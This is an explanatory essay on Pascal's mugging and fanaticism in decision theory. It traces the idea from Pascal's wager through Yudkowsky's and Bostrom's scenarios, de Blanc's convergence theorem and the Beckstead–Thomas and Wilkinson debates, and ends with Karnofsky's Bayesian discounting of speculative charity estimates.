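# Pascal's Mugging in AI Safety Arguments and in Other Decisions about Extreme, Unlikely Outcomes

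## What a Pascal's mugging is

A Pascal's mugging is an argument in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff outweighs every ordinary consideration. In the standard story, a stranger makes a promise or threat so vast that handing over a small sum looks rational, even to a listener who is almost certain that the stranger is lying. The writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the name in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the story its best-known form in 2009. Philosophers use the story to test theories of rational choice. Critics of AI safety, the effort to prevent harm from advanced AI systems, often say that the case for funding it is a Pascal's mugging.

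### Expected value and Pascal's wager

The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, illustrate this with a bet on a fair coin. Heads pays $10 and tails costs $1, so the bet has an expected value of (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = $4.50. Declining is worth nothing. Anyone who cares only about the money, and who values each dollar equally, should therefore take the bet. (Philosophers often call the value of an outcome to the person deciding its "utility", and speak of expected utility.)

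A free lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of $4.5 million also has an expected value of $4.50. Under the rule, the ticket is therefore as good as the coin bet, although the bet pays out half the time and the ticket almost never does. This does no harm in most everyday decisions.

Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, took the same reasoning as far as it will go. Among the unfinished notes of his *Pensées*, which appeared in 1670 after his death, is an argument about belief in God. Earlier philosophers had tried to prove that God exists. Pascal thought reason could not settle the matter and argued that belief is the better bet anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* sets the argument out in a table much like this one, where p is the probability that God exists:

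| | God exists (p) | God does not exist (1 − p) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | infinite | finite | infinite |
| Wager against God | finite | finite | finite |

To wager for God is to believe, or at least to take steps that foster belief, such as going to mass. Pascal begins with even odds but soon notices that his argument doesn't depend on them. Infinity multiplied by any positive number is still infinity, so a one-in-a-trillion chance that God exists would support the wager as well as an even chance. On this reasoning, anyone who grants that God might exist should wager for God.

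The best-known reply is the many-gods objection. Perhaps the most common view, according to Duncan in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, is that this objection is decisive. Denis Diderot wrote in 1746 that an imam could reason just as well this way. The table has a column for the Catholic God but none for any rival, who might reward other believers and punish Catholics for ever. The philosopher James Cargile showed how easy it is to imagine such rivals: for every real number, there might be a god who prefers contemplating that number to any other activity. Once both sides offer possible infinite rewards, the calculation no longer recommends Catholicism over anything else.

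Defenders of the wager answer that the gods are not equally probable. George Schlesinger proposed that when several prospects are infinite, one should choose the most likely. Jeff Jordan dismissed outlandish gods because no tradition backs them. These may be good replies, but the wager was remarkable because it was meant to work at any probability, and with these replies it depends on evidence about which god is more probable.

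Infinity causes a further difficulty. Someone who ignores the wager and goes out for a hamburger still has some small chance of ending up a believer. That chance multiplied by infinity is infinite too, so the hamburger has the same expected value as a life of prayer. Finite rewards can also cause problems, and Pascal's mugging is the finite version of the wager. Hájek and Jackson observe that Pascal's audience is finite, so somebody in it assigns the lowest positive probability to God's existence, and a large enough finite reward would move even that person.

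### The 2007 scenario

In the blog post *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The Matrix is the simulated world in the film of that name. The threat could be real only if our own world were a computer simulation and the mugger were in touch with whoever runs it.

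The mugger's number, 3^^^^3, is in a notation that the computer scientist Donald Knuth devised. A single arrow stands for an ordinary power, so 3^3 is 27. Two arrows repeat the operation, so 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or 3 to the 27th power, which is 7,625,597,484,987. With three arrows, 3^^^3 is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each one the exponent of the one beneath. The known universe has about 10^80 atoms, far too few to write out even 3^^^3 in ordinary digits.

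Yudkowsky agreed with the obvious objection that the threat is wildly improbable, but replied that this hardly helps. A payoff that takes only a few symbols to write can be large enough to outweigh any improbability that a reasonable person would assign to it. If the probability were a decimal point followed by a string of zeros as long as the Bible and then a 1, multiplying it by 3^^^^3 would still give, for all practical purposes, 3^^^^3.

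The many-gods objection doesn't carry over easily either. Infinite rewards are all the same size, so one can argue that they cancel, but finite ones cancel only if they balance exactly. If paying is even slightly more likely to save the victims than to doom them, that difference multiplied by 3^^^^3 is enough to favour paying. In the comments, one reader said that paying could just as well cause the deaths as prevent them. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. The response was that this generalisation doesn't extend to somebody who opens with an outrageous, profitable lie. A more recent proposal by Avram Hiller and Ali Hasan, which Hájek and Jackson report, pairs every mugger with an imaginary twin who offers a similar reward for refusing. Imagining such a twin is easier than showing that he is exactly as likely as the mugger, and with numbers this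 large an approximate match isn't enough.

Yudkowsky's post was about the design of an AI that approximates Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that gives a hypothesis a higher probability the shorter the computer program that expresses it. Such a machine would give the mugger's story a tiny probability, multiply it by the size of the threatened harm and act on the result. A person would dismiss the threat, but the machine has no common sense separate from its code to check the result. If a philosopher made the threat as a joke, it might outweigh everything else in the machine's calculations, including the fate of the Earth.

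Yudkowsky treated this as a defect and asked how to remove it. He said he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than pay the mugger. He considered penalising any hypothesis that needs a great deal of computation. This would defeat the mugger's argument, but it would also favour the theory that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop takes less computation. He said he had no satisfactory solution. The scenario does not include an appeal for money for AI safety, and Yudkowsky later rejected arguments from tiny probabilities as a reason to work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future prospects).

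### Bostrom's dialogue

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned the story into a three-page dialogue with Pascal as the victim. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers to pay Pascal double the wallet's value tomorrow if Pascal hands it over now. Pascal refuses, and refuses again when the mugger offers ten times its value. The mugger then asks how likely he is to keep his promise. Pascal says perhaps one in a thousand, and the mugger offers 2,000 times the wallet's value.

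The wallet holds 10 livres. Pascal sensibly finds the man's promise less credible as it grows. He says there may be one chance in a thousand of getting 100 livres back, but the chance of getting 20,000 is much lower, and he doubts the man has that much money.

So the mugger offers happy life instead of money. He says he is an Operator of the Seventh Dimension and can use magic to supply any finite amount of it. This suits Pascal's stated values, since he puts no limit on the worth of happiness, counts 2,000 happy days as twice as good as 1,000, and has no aversion to risk or preference for getting things sooner. When asked, Pascal gives one chance in a quadrillion that the powers are real, and one in 10 quadrillion that the mugger both has them and will keep any promise he makes that night.

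The 10 livres are worth one happy day to Pascal. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days, with one chance in 10 quadrillion of being kept, would also be worth one day, making it a fair exchange. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, so the expected return is 100 days and the expected net gain is 99. Pascal says he has begun to have doubts about infinite values, but the mugger assures him that the offer is finite, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

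Pascal lowered his probability as the promise rose when the mugger offered money, but when the mugger offered magic, he gave a single probability for promises of every size before hearing which one he would get. The mugger could then choose whatever number he needed. Somebody who wants to keep the wallet can reject that single probability, deny that happiness adds up without limit, or refuse to act on chances as small as one in 10 quadrillion.

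What the mugger says matters less than it seems to. Hájek and Jackson point out that any stranger in a stadium crowd might, with some tiny probability, repay Pascal as richly as the mugger promises to, even if the stranger never asked for his wallet. By the same reasoning, Pascal ought to walk up and offer it. Other strangers might repay him with ages of misery. Nobody can tell what the expected value of handing over the wallet is once every such possibility is included.

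### How the phrase spread

People were already using the term "Pascal's wager" loosely by the time Bostrom wrote. In *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009), Yudkowsky described telling a lunch companion that if physics turned out to allow humanity an infinite future, losing it would outweigh every finite mistake. The companion asked whether that was a form of Pascal's wager. Yudkowsky had met the same response in discussions of cryonics, the freezing of people at death in the hope that later technology can revive them. In his view, the wager fails because its probability is tiny and equally large, equally unlikely payoffs favor the opposite choice, not because the reward is large. He complained that his critics were reasoning backwards. They saw that the payoff was large enough for the argument to go through even at a tiny probability, concluded that the probability must be tiny, and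 decided there was no need to think about it.

That is a fair criticism of a bad inference, but it doesn't show that cryonics, or anything else with a large payoff, has a non-negligible probability of success. Showing that would require separate evidence.

The meaning of "Pascal's mugging" then shifted too. By 2013, in *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky regretted inventing the phrase, because people were using it for the feeling of being mugged when a charity describes enormous stakes, whatever the probability. He also thought Bostrom's figures were too small to raise the original problem. A thousand quadrillion is 10^18, and he was willing to put the chance that a stranger has such powers below one in 10^18. He had been worried about numbers far larger than the number of atoms in the visible universe.

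People have often repeated this complaint since. *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager*, a post on the newsletter site Substack, describes how readers were quick to call an argument for caring about insects a mugging, although it used a probability of 10 percent. *Pascal's mugging*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, also calls it an error to apply the term to high stakes regardless of probability. The forum is the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways of doing good. The entry compares work on AI safety to voting, where one ballot seldom decides anything but few people feel swindled by the argument for casting it. Many in the movement favour AI safety work, so the comparison comes from the side defending it, and whether it holds depends on the numbers involved.

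The loose use confuses discussion because the speaker may mean that the catastrophe is too improbable to bother with, that it is probable enough but a donation would do nothing about it, or that the probability was made up. Answering one of these complaints does not answer the others. For example, a defender of AI safety who shows that the danger is far from negligible has not shown what a given sum of money would change. Nobody would call it a mugging when a doctor tells a patient that a mole has a one in ten chance of being a dangerous cancer, although the stakes are high there too.

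Still, the suspicion behind the loose use has some basis, because someone who wants money has a reason to inflate the stakes. One commenter on the 2007 post argued that a number stops being informative once it is too large for the listener to check or even properly imagine.

### Four questions to ask of any such argument

Both stories contain a tail claim, a claim that an unlikely outcome is so extreme that it should weigh heavily in a decision now. Many sensible arguments contain one too, such as the one for buying fire insurance. Four questions help tell sensible arguments from muggings.

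1. How likely is the act to make the difference? This is the probability that the act averts a catastrophe which would otherwise have happened, and it can be minute even when the catastrophe itself is likely. Bostrom's Pascal puts his chance of collecting at one in 10 quadrillion.

2. Does evidence other than the size of the payoff support that probability? The mugger in the dialogue offers his pale face and black clothes. A fire insurer has records of fires.

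3. Are there opposite payoffs of similar size and likelihood? This is the many-gods objection in general form. It has most force where nobody knows anything about the mechanism, since then a story in which the act backfires is as easy to tell as one in which it succeeds.

4. Does the case for acting survive if one counts only the stakes known to exist? The people in the 2007 threat live, if they live anywhere, in a simulation that nobody has observed. Leave them out and there is no reason left to part with five dollars. A householder who leaves out everything speculative still has a house that can burn.

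## Why the problem arises for any expected value calculation

The muggers of 2007 and 2009 both claim magic powers, but a mugging can work without magic. It works whenever the payoff on offer can grow faster than the listener's doubt. That can happen with years of life, lives saved or anything else that people value without an upper limit.

### How a payoff can outgrow its improbability

Solomonoff induction starts from a simplicity prior, which gives simpler claims higher probabilities before any evidence comes in. In the usual version, each extra binary digit of description halves a claim's probability. If writing one more of Knuth's arrows takes ten extra digits, the claim becomes 2^10, or about a thousand, times less probable. But adding one arrow to 3^^3 to make 3^^^3 raises the payoff from 7.6 trillion to an exponential tower of 7.6 trillion threes. A sensible listener may give large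 promises far lower probabilities than a prior based only on description length would, as Bostrom's Pascal did while the mugger was still offering money.

Suppose someone has an endless list of hypotheses about what an act might achieve. She gives hypothesis number n a probability of 1/2^n, and if it is true, the act is worth 3^n. Her probabilities (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on) add up to 1, as they should. The table shows the expected value calculation row by row.

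| n | Probability | Payoff | Product | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 9 | 2.25 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 27 | 3.375 | 7.125 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 59,049 | 57.7 | 170 |
| 100 | about 8 × 10^−31 | about 5 × 10^47 | about 4 × 10^17 | about 1.2 × 10^18 |

Each product is 1.5 times the one before, so the total grows without limit (it diverges). The hundredth hypothesis has a probability below one in 10^30, yet it supplies a third of the total up to that point, and the next one adds more. If the payoffs grew more slowly, say as 1.5^n, the products would shrink and the total would approach 3.

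Most acts can do harm as well as good. If the even-numbered hypotheses bring losses of the same size instead of gains, the running total goes 1.5, −0.75, 2.63, −2.44, 5.16 and so on. The swings keep growing, so the act has no expected value, not even an infinite one.

The St. Petersburg paradox, known to mathematicians since the eighteenth century, involves a similar series. A casino tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The casino pays 2 if the first heads comes on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on, doubling each time. Each payout multiplied by its probability is 1 (half of 2, a quarter of 4, an eighth of 8), so the expected value is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. Judged by expected value, a single game is worth any finite sum, even though three games in four pay 4 or less.

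The original St. Petersburg game paid in money, and a rich winner gets little from another coin. This doesn't solve the problem if the casino pays in units of utility instead, an observation that Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, trace back at least to the mathematician Karl Menger in 1934. As long as utility has no upper limit, the game is better than any prize it can pay. If two people play separate games, the first player should want to swap whatever she wins for the second player's unseen result, even though the two games were equally good to begin with.

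### De Blanc's theorem

The series above diverges because its numbers were convenient. The mathematician Peter de Blanc proved that a whole class of idealised agents cannot avoid the trouble. The agent studied by de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, puts a whole number into an unknown environment and gets a whole number back. It has tried only finitely many inputs so far. The proof needs three assumptions:

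- The agent takes seriously every rule that a computer program could carry out and that fits the results so far, and gives each one a probability above zero.
- The probabilities don't shrink too wildly. For each rule, a program can calculate some number above zero that the probability is sure not to fall below.
- Utility has no limit in size, whether as benefit or as harm, and a program can calculate a lower estimate of that size which also grows without limit.

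Under these assumptions, the expected utility of any input the agent hasn't yet tried is undefined.

The proof relies on how fast a program's output can grow. If all possible programs are listed in order, then for each number x there is a largest output that any of the first x programs produces from the untried input. No program can calculate this maximum for every x, because it exceeds every computable function infinitely often. (It is related to the "Busy Beaver" numbers, which Tibor Radó described in 1962.) The probabilities, though, can shrink only about as fast as some computable function allows. Probability times utility is therefore at least 1 in absolute value infinitely often, and a sum with infinitely many terms of that size cannot converge.

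It follows that when a program can calculate the utility function itself, expected utilities exist for such an agent only if utility is bounded above and below. De Blanc extended the result in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) to agents that choose between whole policies using a prior like Solomonoff's. He lists several possible solutions, including considering fewer hypotheses, and bounded utility is the simplest of them.

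An agent that considers only the mugger's threat will find that paying has the higher expected value. An agent that considers every computable possibility gets no answer, so it has no reason to pay or to refuse. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that anyone should pay a mugger. It also doesn't apply to an ordinary donor who considers a short list of outcomes. Her expected value is always defined, though a single improbable outcome may still supply nearly all of it.

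### Fifty thousand trades with the devil

Beckstead and Thomas show that replacing expected value with another rule doesn't remove the difficulty. They imagine someone on their deathbed who holds a ticket from God for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket good for ten years, with a 99.9 percent chance of working. The trade seems excellent, because it gives ten times the life for a 0.1 percent cut in the odds. The devil then repeats the offer on the same terms, making it 50,000 times in all.

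| Deal | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.997 |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

The patient dies that night, as was predictable. Each trade looked like an improvement, but over the whole series the patient gave up a guaranteed year of life for a very small chance of getting anything.

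The general argument has four steps.

1. Start with any good for certain.
2. Suppose that a big enough increase in a payoff can always make up for a slight enough cut in its probability. Then some slightly less likely gamble is better than the certain good.
3. By the same supposition, a gamble slightly less likely again is better than that one. A finite number of such steps brings the probability as low as one likes.
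4. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. So the last gamble, with its minute chance of a vast payoff, is better than the certain good.

Every theory of how to value gambles must accept the conclusion, reject step 2, or reject step 4. Beckstead and Thomas call accepting the conclusion recklessness. It is nearly the same as fanaticism, the view that for any certain good, some vast enough good is better even at an arbitrarily small probability. Rejecting step 2 is timidity, the view that beyond some point no increase in the payoff, however large, justifies a tiny extra risk. Rejecting step 4 means denying that "better than" is transitive.

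None of those steps involves multiplying a probability by a value. They also don't specify the payoff, so it could be people cured, good lives created or centuries of civilisation. A mirror-image argument applies to harms, with years of suffering in place of years of happiness.

Timidity has strange results, though it may look sensible. Suppose a raffle has a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives. A second raffle has the same chance of winning, but 99 percent of winning draws save 10,000 lives and the other 1 percent save 999. The second raffle is surely better. Each further raffle multiplies the larger number by ten and lowers the smaller by one, until 1 percent of winning draws save nobody. That last raffle has a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10^1,003 people. A timid theory of saving lives can rank it below the first, although each raffle is an obvious improvement on the one before.

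Timidity can still favor long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a Utopia whose historians cannot quite rule out that past generations hid a terrible history. If value has a ceiling and the world is already close to it, a modest benefit to everybody alive adds almost nothing. It could then be better to help a few people in a way that works only if past generations did hide such a history, because the world would then be far below the ceiling.

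Fanatics have to accept that a gamble built like the St. Petersburg game can be better than every one of its possible outcomes. They also have difficulty refusing Pascal's original wager, because someone who would give up any finite life for a tiny chance of a long enough finite one should be at least as willing to give it up for the same chance of living forever. Anyone who accepts the mugger's reasoning in general therefore ends up accepting the wager too, even though the mugging's finite payoffs were supposed to separate the two.

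A person who rejects transitivity could prefer each new ticket to the last but the original to the final one, and would then trade in a circle forever. Beckstead and Thomas do not explore this option, and they do not choose between recklessness and timidity.

### Dyson's Wager

Philosophers have more often used fanaticism to discredit a theory than argued for it. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* does argue for it, but begins with a case that seems to count against it. A donor can give $2,000 to one of two charities. The first would spend the money on bed nets and would certainly prevent one death from malaria. The second does research on computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the far future. The physicist Freeman Dyson had proposed that positronium could sustain thinking beings indefinitely if the universe has the right structure, which it probably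 doesn't. There is a minute chance that this donation, and nothing else, would lead to infinitely many blissful lives.

Under expected value theory, the donor should fund the research even if the chance of success is one in 10^100. With an infinite payoff, this is close to Pascal's wager, but Wilkinson's claim also covers finite payoffs. For any chance of success above zero, some finite number of blissful lives would be enough to justify the funding. He admits that he finds this counterintuitive, but replies that intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one experiment, mock jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss.

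These are real mistakes, but they involve probabilities large enough to matter over an ordinary lifetime. They don't show that disregarding a 1 in 10^100 chance is also a mistake.

The usual practical defence of using expected value is that it works out well in the long run. The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that people live only once and don't get a long run. Wilkinson answers that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, so even very unlikely gambles eventually succeed. If the chance of success is one in 10^100, this takes an extraordinary number of people. Eight billion people who had each taken such a gamble every second since the Big Bang would have made fewer than 10^28 attempts. Wilkinson does think it plausible that the universe contains infinitely many decision-makers, and the reply seems to depend on this.

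His better arguments concern consistency. Suppose someone would rather save one life for certain than take a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number of lives. If she would give up one certain extra day of life for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving enough lives, then her preference reverses when every payoff is scaled up until the day becomes a lifetime, although the choice has the same structure. If she would not give up the day, or even a second, for that chance of saving any number of lives, then there are two probabilities, as close together as one likes, such that she prefers a trivial benefit at the higher probability to an astronomical benefit at the lower.

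The scaling half of this argument is weaker for anyone who thinks value has a ceiling. Wilkinson assumes that each extra life adds the same amount of value no matter how many lives there already are. Without that assumption, doubling the number of lives might not double the value at stake.

### The Egyptology argument

If a world is better the higher its average welfare, then whether it is good to have a child depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, since their lives count towards the average. Most philosophers find this absurd, and it is an old objection to the average view in population ethics. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson adapts an argument from Beckstead and Thomas to show that people who reject fanaticism face the same objection.

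Suppose someone today must choose between X and Y. X has a good chance of producing a vast benefit, and Y has a much smaller chance of producing a modest one. Nobody knows whether things went well in ancient Egypt, but suppose that the uncertainty happens to line up with the choice like this:

| | Likely case | Very unlikely case | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | vast benefit | nothing | nothing |
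| Y | nothing | modest benefit | nothing |
| Ancient Egypt | modest benefit | nothing | nothing |
| X with Egypt | vast + modest | nothing | nothing |
| Y with Egypt | modest | modest | nothing |

If Egypt is left out of the sum, X is plainly better than Y. If Egypt is included, Y gives a slightly higher chance of a modest total and X a slightly lower chance of a vast one, so choosing X over Y means accepting the devil's trade again. Anyone who rejects fanaticism but keeps transitivity must refuse some trade of this form. In that case, they prefer X to Y when they ignore Egypt but not when they count it, even though nothing they do affects Egypt.

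The argument depends on two principles. Under separability, adding the same unaffected background to both options never changes which is better. Under stochastic dominance, one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, shows that these principles, though both sound undeniable, contradict each other if the number of happy lives is all that matters. He draws on a theorem by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane that Zachary Goodsell had applied to population ethics.

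Wilkinson gives a short version of the contradiction, using two gambles on the same coin toss. In gamble H, heads starts a St. Petersburg game and tails pays nothing. In gamble T, tails starts the game and heads pays nothing. H and T are equally good. If someone in a distant galaxy is also playing H, on the same coin and with the same results, then choosing H here makes the total payoff nothing half the time, and otherwise 4, 8, 16 and so on, with chances of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Choosing T here means that one of the two gambles pays out whichever way the coin lands. The total is then 2 half the time, and otherwise the same payoffs with the same chances as before. T is now clearly better, because it gives a half chance of 2 instead of a half chance of nothing. So the background has changed the ranking of two equally good gambles. A fanatic, who has to allow that such games are possible,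 cannot keep both principles.

Wilkinson's earlier paper had another version, about the ancient Indus Valley. If someone is uncertain enough about how well life went there, a long shot combined with that uncertainty can stochastically dominate a safe option combined with it. Those who reject fanaticism would then have to call the long shot better. Yet they know that whatever they found by studying the subject, they would conclude that the long shot was no better. Russell replies that fanatics are in the same position. A fanatic offered two independent St. Petersburg games, one with slightly higher prizes, should prefer the improved game. But she knows that once she sees its result, which will be finite, she will wish she had the other game.

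Wilkinson's repair is to ignore unaffected events only when they are statistically independent of the options, as events in ancient Egypt normally are. This blocks the coin example, because H there is not independent of H here. The restricted principle still supports fanaticism if the background uncertainty is wide enough. It supports nearly every verdict of expected value theory, so it also rules out almost all caution about risk, which many people who dislike fanaticism will count against it. Russell had considered a different restriction, to backgrounds with finitely many possible outcomes, and doubted that anyone could justify the narrow principle without also justifying the broad one. Wilkinson agrees about that restriction, which would make today's choices depend on whether Queen Nefertiti once played a St. Petersburg game. He defends his own restriction by arguing that if learning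 about the background could only add a constant to every outcome, the choice remains the same.

That is a reasonable defence, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Russell describes a rival view that also keeps Egypt out of the decision, by giving each region of the universe its own ceiling on value. The drawback is that no improvement far away, however large, can make up for a big enough loss nearby. He concludes that every consistent position is strange and that it is too early to be confident in any of them. Tarsney (2023) points out in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that we can deny that reason requires us to take extreme long shots without saying that reason forbids them. He thinks people who dislike fanaticism should hold that, in some of these choices, reason doesn't require either option.

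### From the theory to a real choice

If the payoffs can be anything, ordinary facts should be enough for a mugging. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a mugger in a present-day pub tries this on a descendant of Pascal because he wants a pint of beer. He cites published research suggesting that the Earth could stay habitable for a billion years and support ten quadrillion future lives. He then says that a secret group is about to release a plague that will end humanity, and that the brewery that makes the beer also runs the only laboratory close to a vaccine but is £2 short on its electricity bill.

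Pascal gives a one in a billion chance that there will be a plague, and a one in a million chance of the rest of the story being true if there is. The combined chance is one in a quadrillion, so with ten quadrillion lives at stake, buying the pint saves ten lives in expectation. He objects that humanity will almost certainly die out early from some other cause, and puts the chance of that at 99 percent. Buying the pint still saves a tenth of a life in expectation, or 2,000 days at the mugger's assumed 20,000 days per life (the mugger mistakenly says 200), and Pascal buys it.

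The mugger warns Pascal that every choice will be like this. If he drives to one shop, he might hit a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies that the other shop has bright orange packaging, which might put some future leader in a rash mood. When he suggests that such stories cancel out, the mugger gives the familiar answer that finite payoffs would have to cancel exactly.

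However, no one can say which shop any remaining difference favours. Someone who always maximised expected value would have to spend his life on questions he cannot answer. Giving to charity raises the same problem, since a child saved from malaria might grow up to start a war or prevent one. Anyone who maximises expected value without a ceiling faces this problem, whatever cause they support, including AI safety.

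Balfour's example also differs from the magical ones in a way that helps the victim, because the mugger takes his figure of ten quadrillion from published estimates and cannot simply raise it when Pascal hesitates. If Pascal had given the whole story one chance in 10^24, the pint would have been worth about 17 seconds of one person's life, even without his objection about early extinction. The result depends entirely on probabilities that he made up at the bar. Because the payoff is fixed, it matters a great deal whether those probabilities are right, and evidence can sometimes help to decide that.

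Some improbable outcomes also rest on much better evidence than others. Kaczmarek's unpublished draft *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* compares two people who ask for pocket change. One offers to save a quadrillion people in another dimension by magic. The other is a warlord who will release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now. Kaczmarek would refuse the magician and pay the warlord, even if the expected values were equal. Snow in Los Angeles is very unlikely, but it fits everything we know about weather, whereas believing the magician would require us to abandon our picture of the world.

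Tarsney adds that in real choices, the outcome itself seldom has a tiny probability. A voter's candidate may already have an even chance of winning, which her vote raises very slightly. He describes work on existential risks, including those from AI, in the same way, as lowering a non-trivial probability of catastrophe by a little. He doesn't think this removes the discomfort. Giving up a certain benefit to raise the chance of an enormous one from 50 percent to very slightly more will seem to many people as fanatical as betting on a minute chance alone. But rules that block the devil's final trades can still permit that kind of sacrifice, so rejecting fanaticism doesn't by itself settle whether to vote or to fund such work. That also depends on how much a particular vote or donation changes the probability, and the theorems above don't give that figure.

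## Charity estimates that rest on weak evidence

Charity evaluators have to estimate how much good a donation does, often from poor data, and a donor who relies on their figures can face something like Pascal's mugging even if everybody is honest. Suppose field trials suggest that $1,000 spent on bed nets does five times as much good as the same money given to an average charity. A back-of-the-envelope calculation for a speculative charity multiplies half a dozen guesses together and gets 1,000 times as much. The speculative charity looks 200 times better than bed nets, and would still look better if the donor cut its figure by 99 percent. Its figure is so high partly because nobody has measured anything that might lower it.

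### Karnofsky's objection

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized this way of choosing in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), calling it the "explicit expected value" approach. A donor using it writes down a formula, fills it in with rough guesses, and accepts the result as long as the guesses seem as likely to be too low as too high.

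One of Karnofsky's examples came from Will Crouch of Giving What We Can, a group that encourages people to give to effective charities. The charity Deworm the World spent about 74 percent of its money on deworming programmes, at a published cost of $3.40 per year of healthy life. Crouch reasoned that even if the charity wasted the rest, the cost would be only $4.60, which he still considered excellent. His calculation allowed for waste but not for errors in the $3.40 figure. In a follow-up post the same year, GiveWell reported major problems with the source of such figures. Karnofsky had also met many people who thought that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best, because "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough.

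He thought the approach failed a common-sense test. Under it, someone who can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit should apparently let the child drown if she guesses wildly that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. If donors followed it, charities would have no reason to publish details that might lower their estimates. Donors would also seldom have a reason to pay for a sceptical investigation, although they need one most when a very high estimate rests on thin information.

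Rating sites had already faced a simple version of this problem. A restaurant with three reviews averaging five stars is probably not better than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. BeerAdvocate, which ranks beers, therefore gave each beer the equivalent of ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66. With this adjustment, a beer with three five-star reviews scores only about 3.97, while one with 100 scores about 4.88.

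### The adjustment, worked through

A charity estimate has no number of reviews, so Karnofsky used its margin of error instead. Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for him. The prior is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation s, and it describes what the donor expects before seeing the estimate. The estimate is x, and its error is also normal, with standard deviation e. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, then gives:

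adjusted value = (m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

The adjusted estimate is a weighted average of the prior mean and the original estimate. Each is weighted by one divided by the square of its spread, so doubling the original estimate's spread cuts its weight to a quarter.

Let m = 1 and s = 1, so the average charity does one unit of good and about two-thirds of charities do between zero and two. The bed net estimate is 5 with an error of 1, so its adjusted value is (1 + 5) / (1 + 1) = 3. The speculative estimate is 1,000 with an error of 1,000, so its adjusted value is (1 + 0.001) / (1 + 0.000001), or about 1.001. That is almost the same as what the donor would have expected from any charity without the estimate. She should expect bed nets to do about three times as much good as the speculative charity.

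A bolder claim doesn't help. The table keeps the same prior and lets the error grow in step with the estimate.

| Estimate, with an error of the same size | Adjusted value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2.4 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 1.001 |

Karnofsky set the prior mean at 0, so the adjusted value of an estimate X is X/(X² + 1), which is just under 1/X when X is large. On this model, a threat to harm one person should carry more weight than a threat to harm 100, and a threat to harm 3^^^3 people should carry almost none. This answers the mugger without putting a ceiling on value or ignoring small probabilities. An arbitrary discount can fail, since taking 99.99 percent off a claim of one million units still leaves 100, whereas Karnofsky's formula leaves about a millionth of one unit.

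More evidence can make a high estimate more credible. With a prior mean of 0, one rough estimate can raise the adjusted value to at most 0.5, but two independent ones that agree can raise it to about 0.71. The limit rises with the square root of the number of estimates, so reaching 5 would take 100 of them. Karnofsky warned that real estimates are rarely independent, because they reuse the same data and assumptions. He recommended checking a charity's story from many angles, as an investigative journalist would, rather than refining the calculation.

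All of this is compatible with expected value as a goal. The philosopher Toby Ord, a founder of Giving What We Can, complained in the comments that the post conflated the goal with the way people calculate it. Amodei replied that the goal may be right, but explicit calculations are usually misleading because they are too hard to do well. Karnofsky trusted his intuitions more than his model. He declined to give a prior for charities because it isn't clear whether to compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, with health charities or with all charities. Donors must therefore choose m and s by intuition, and the result depends heavily on both.

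### What the bell curve contributes

The result also depends on letting the error grow with the claim. If the error stayed at 1,000 while the estimate rose to a billion, the formula would give an adjusted value of about 1,001, and a mugger could again succeed by naming a larger number. Karnofsky's defence was that a rough estimate of any size has about the same chance of being worthless. One commenter found this bizarre and thought that suspicion of high estimates belonged only in the prior. Karnofsky's assumption seems right for a mugger, who can name any number, but less convincing for a calculation in which most of the steps rest on measurements.

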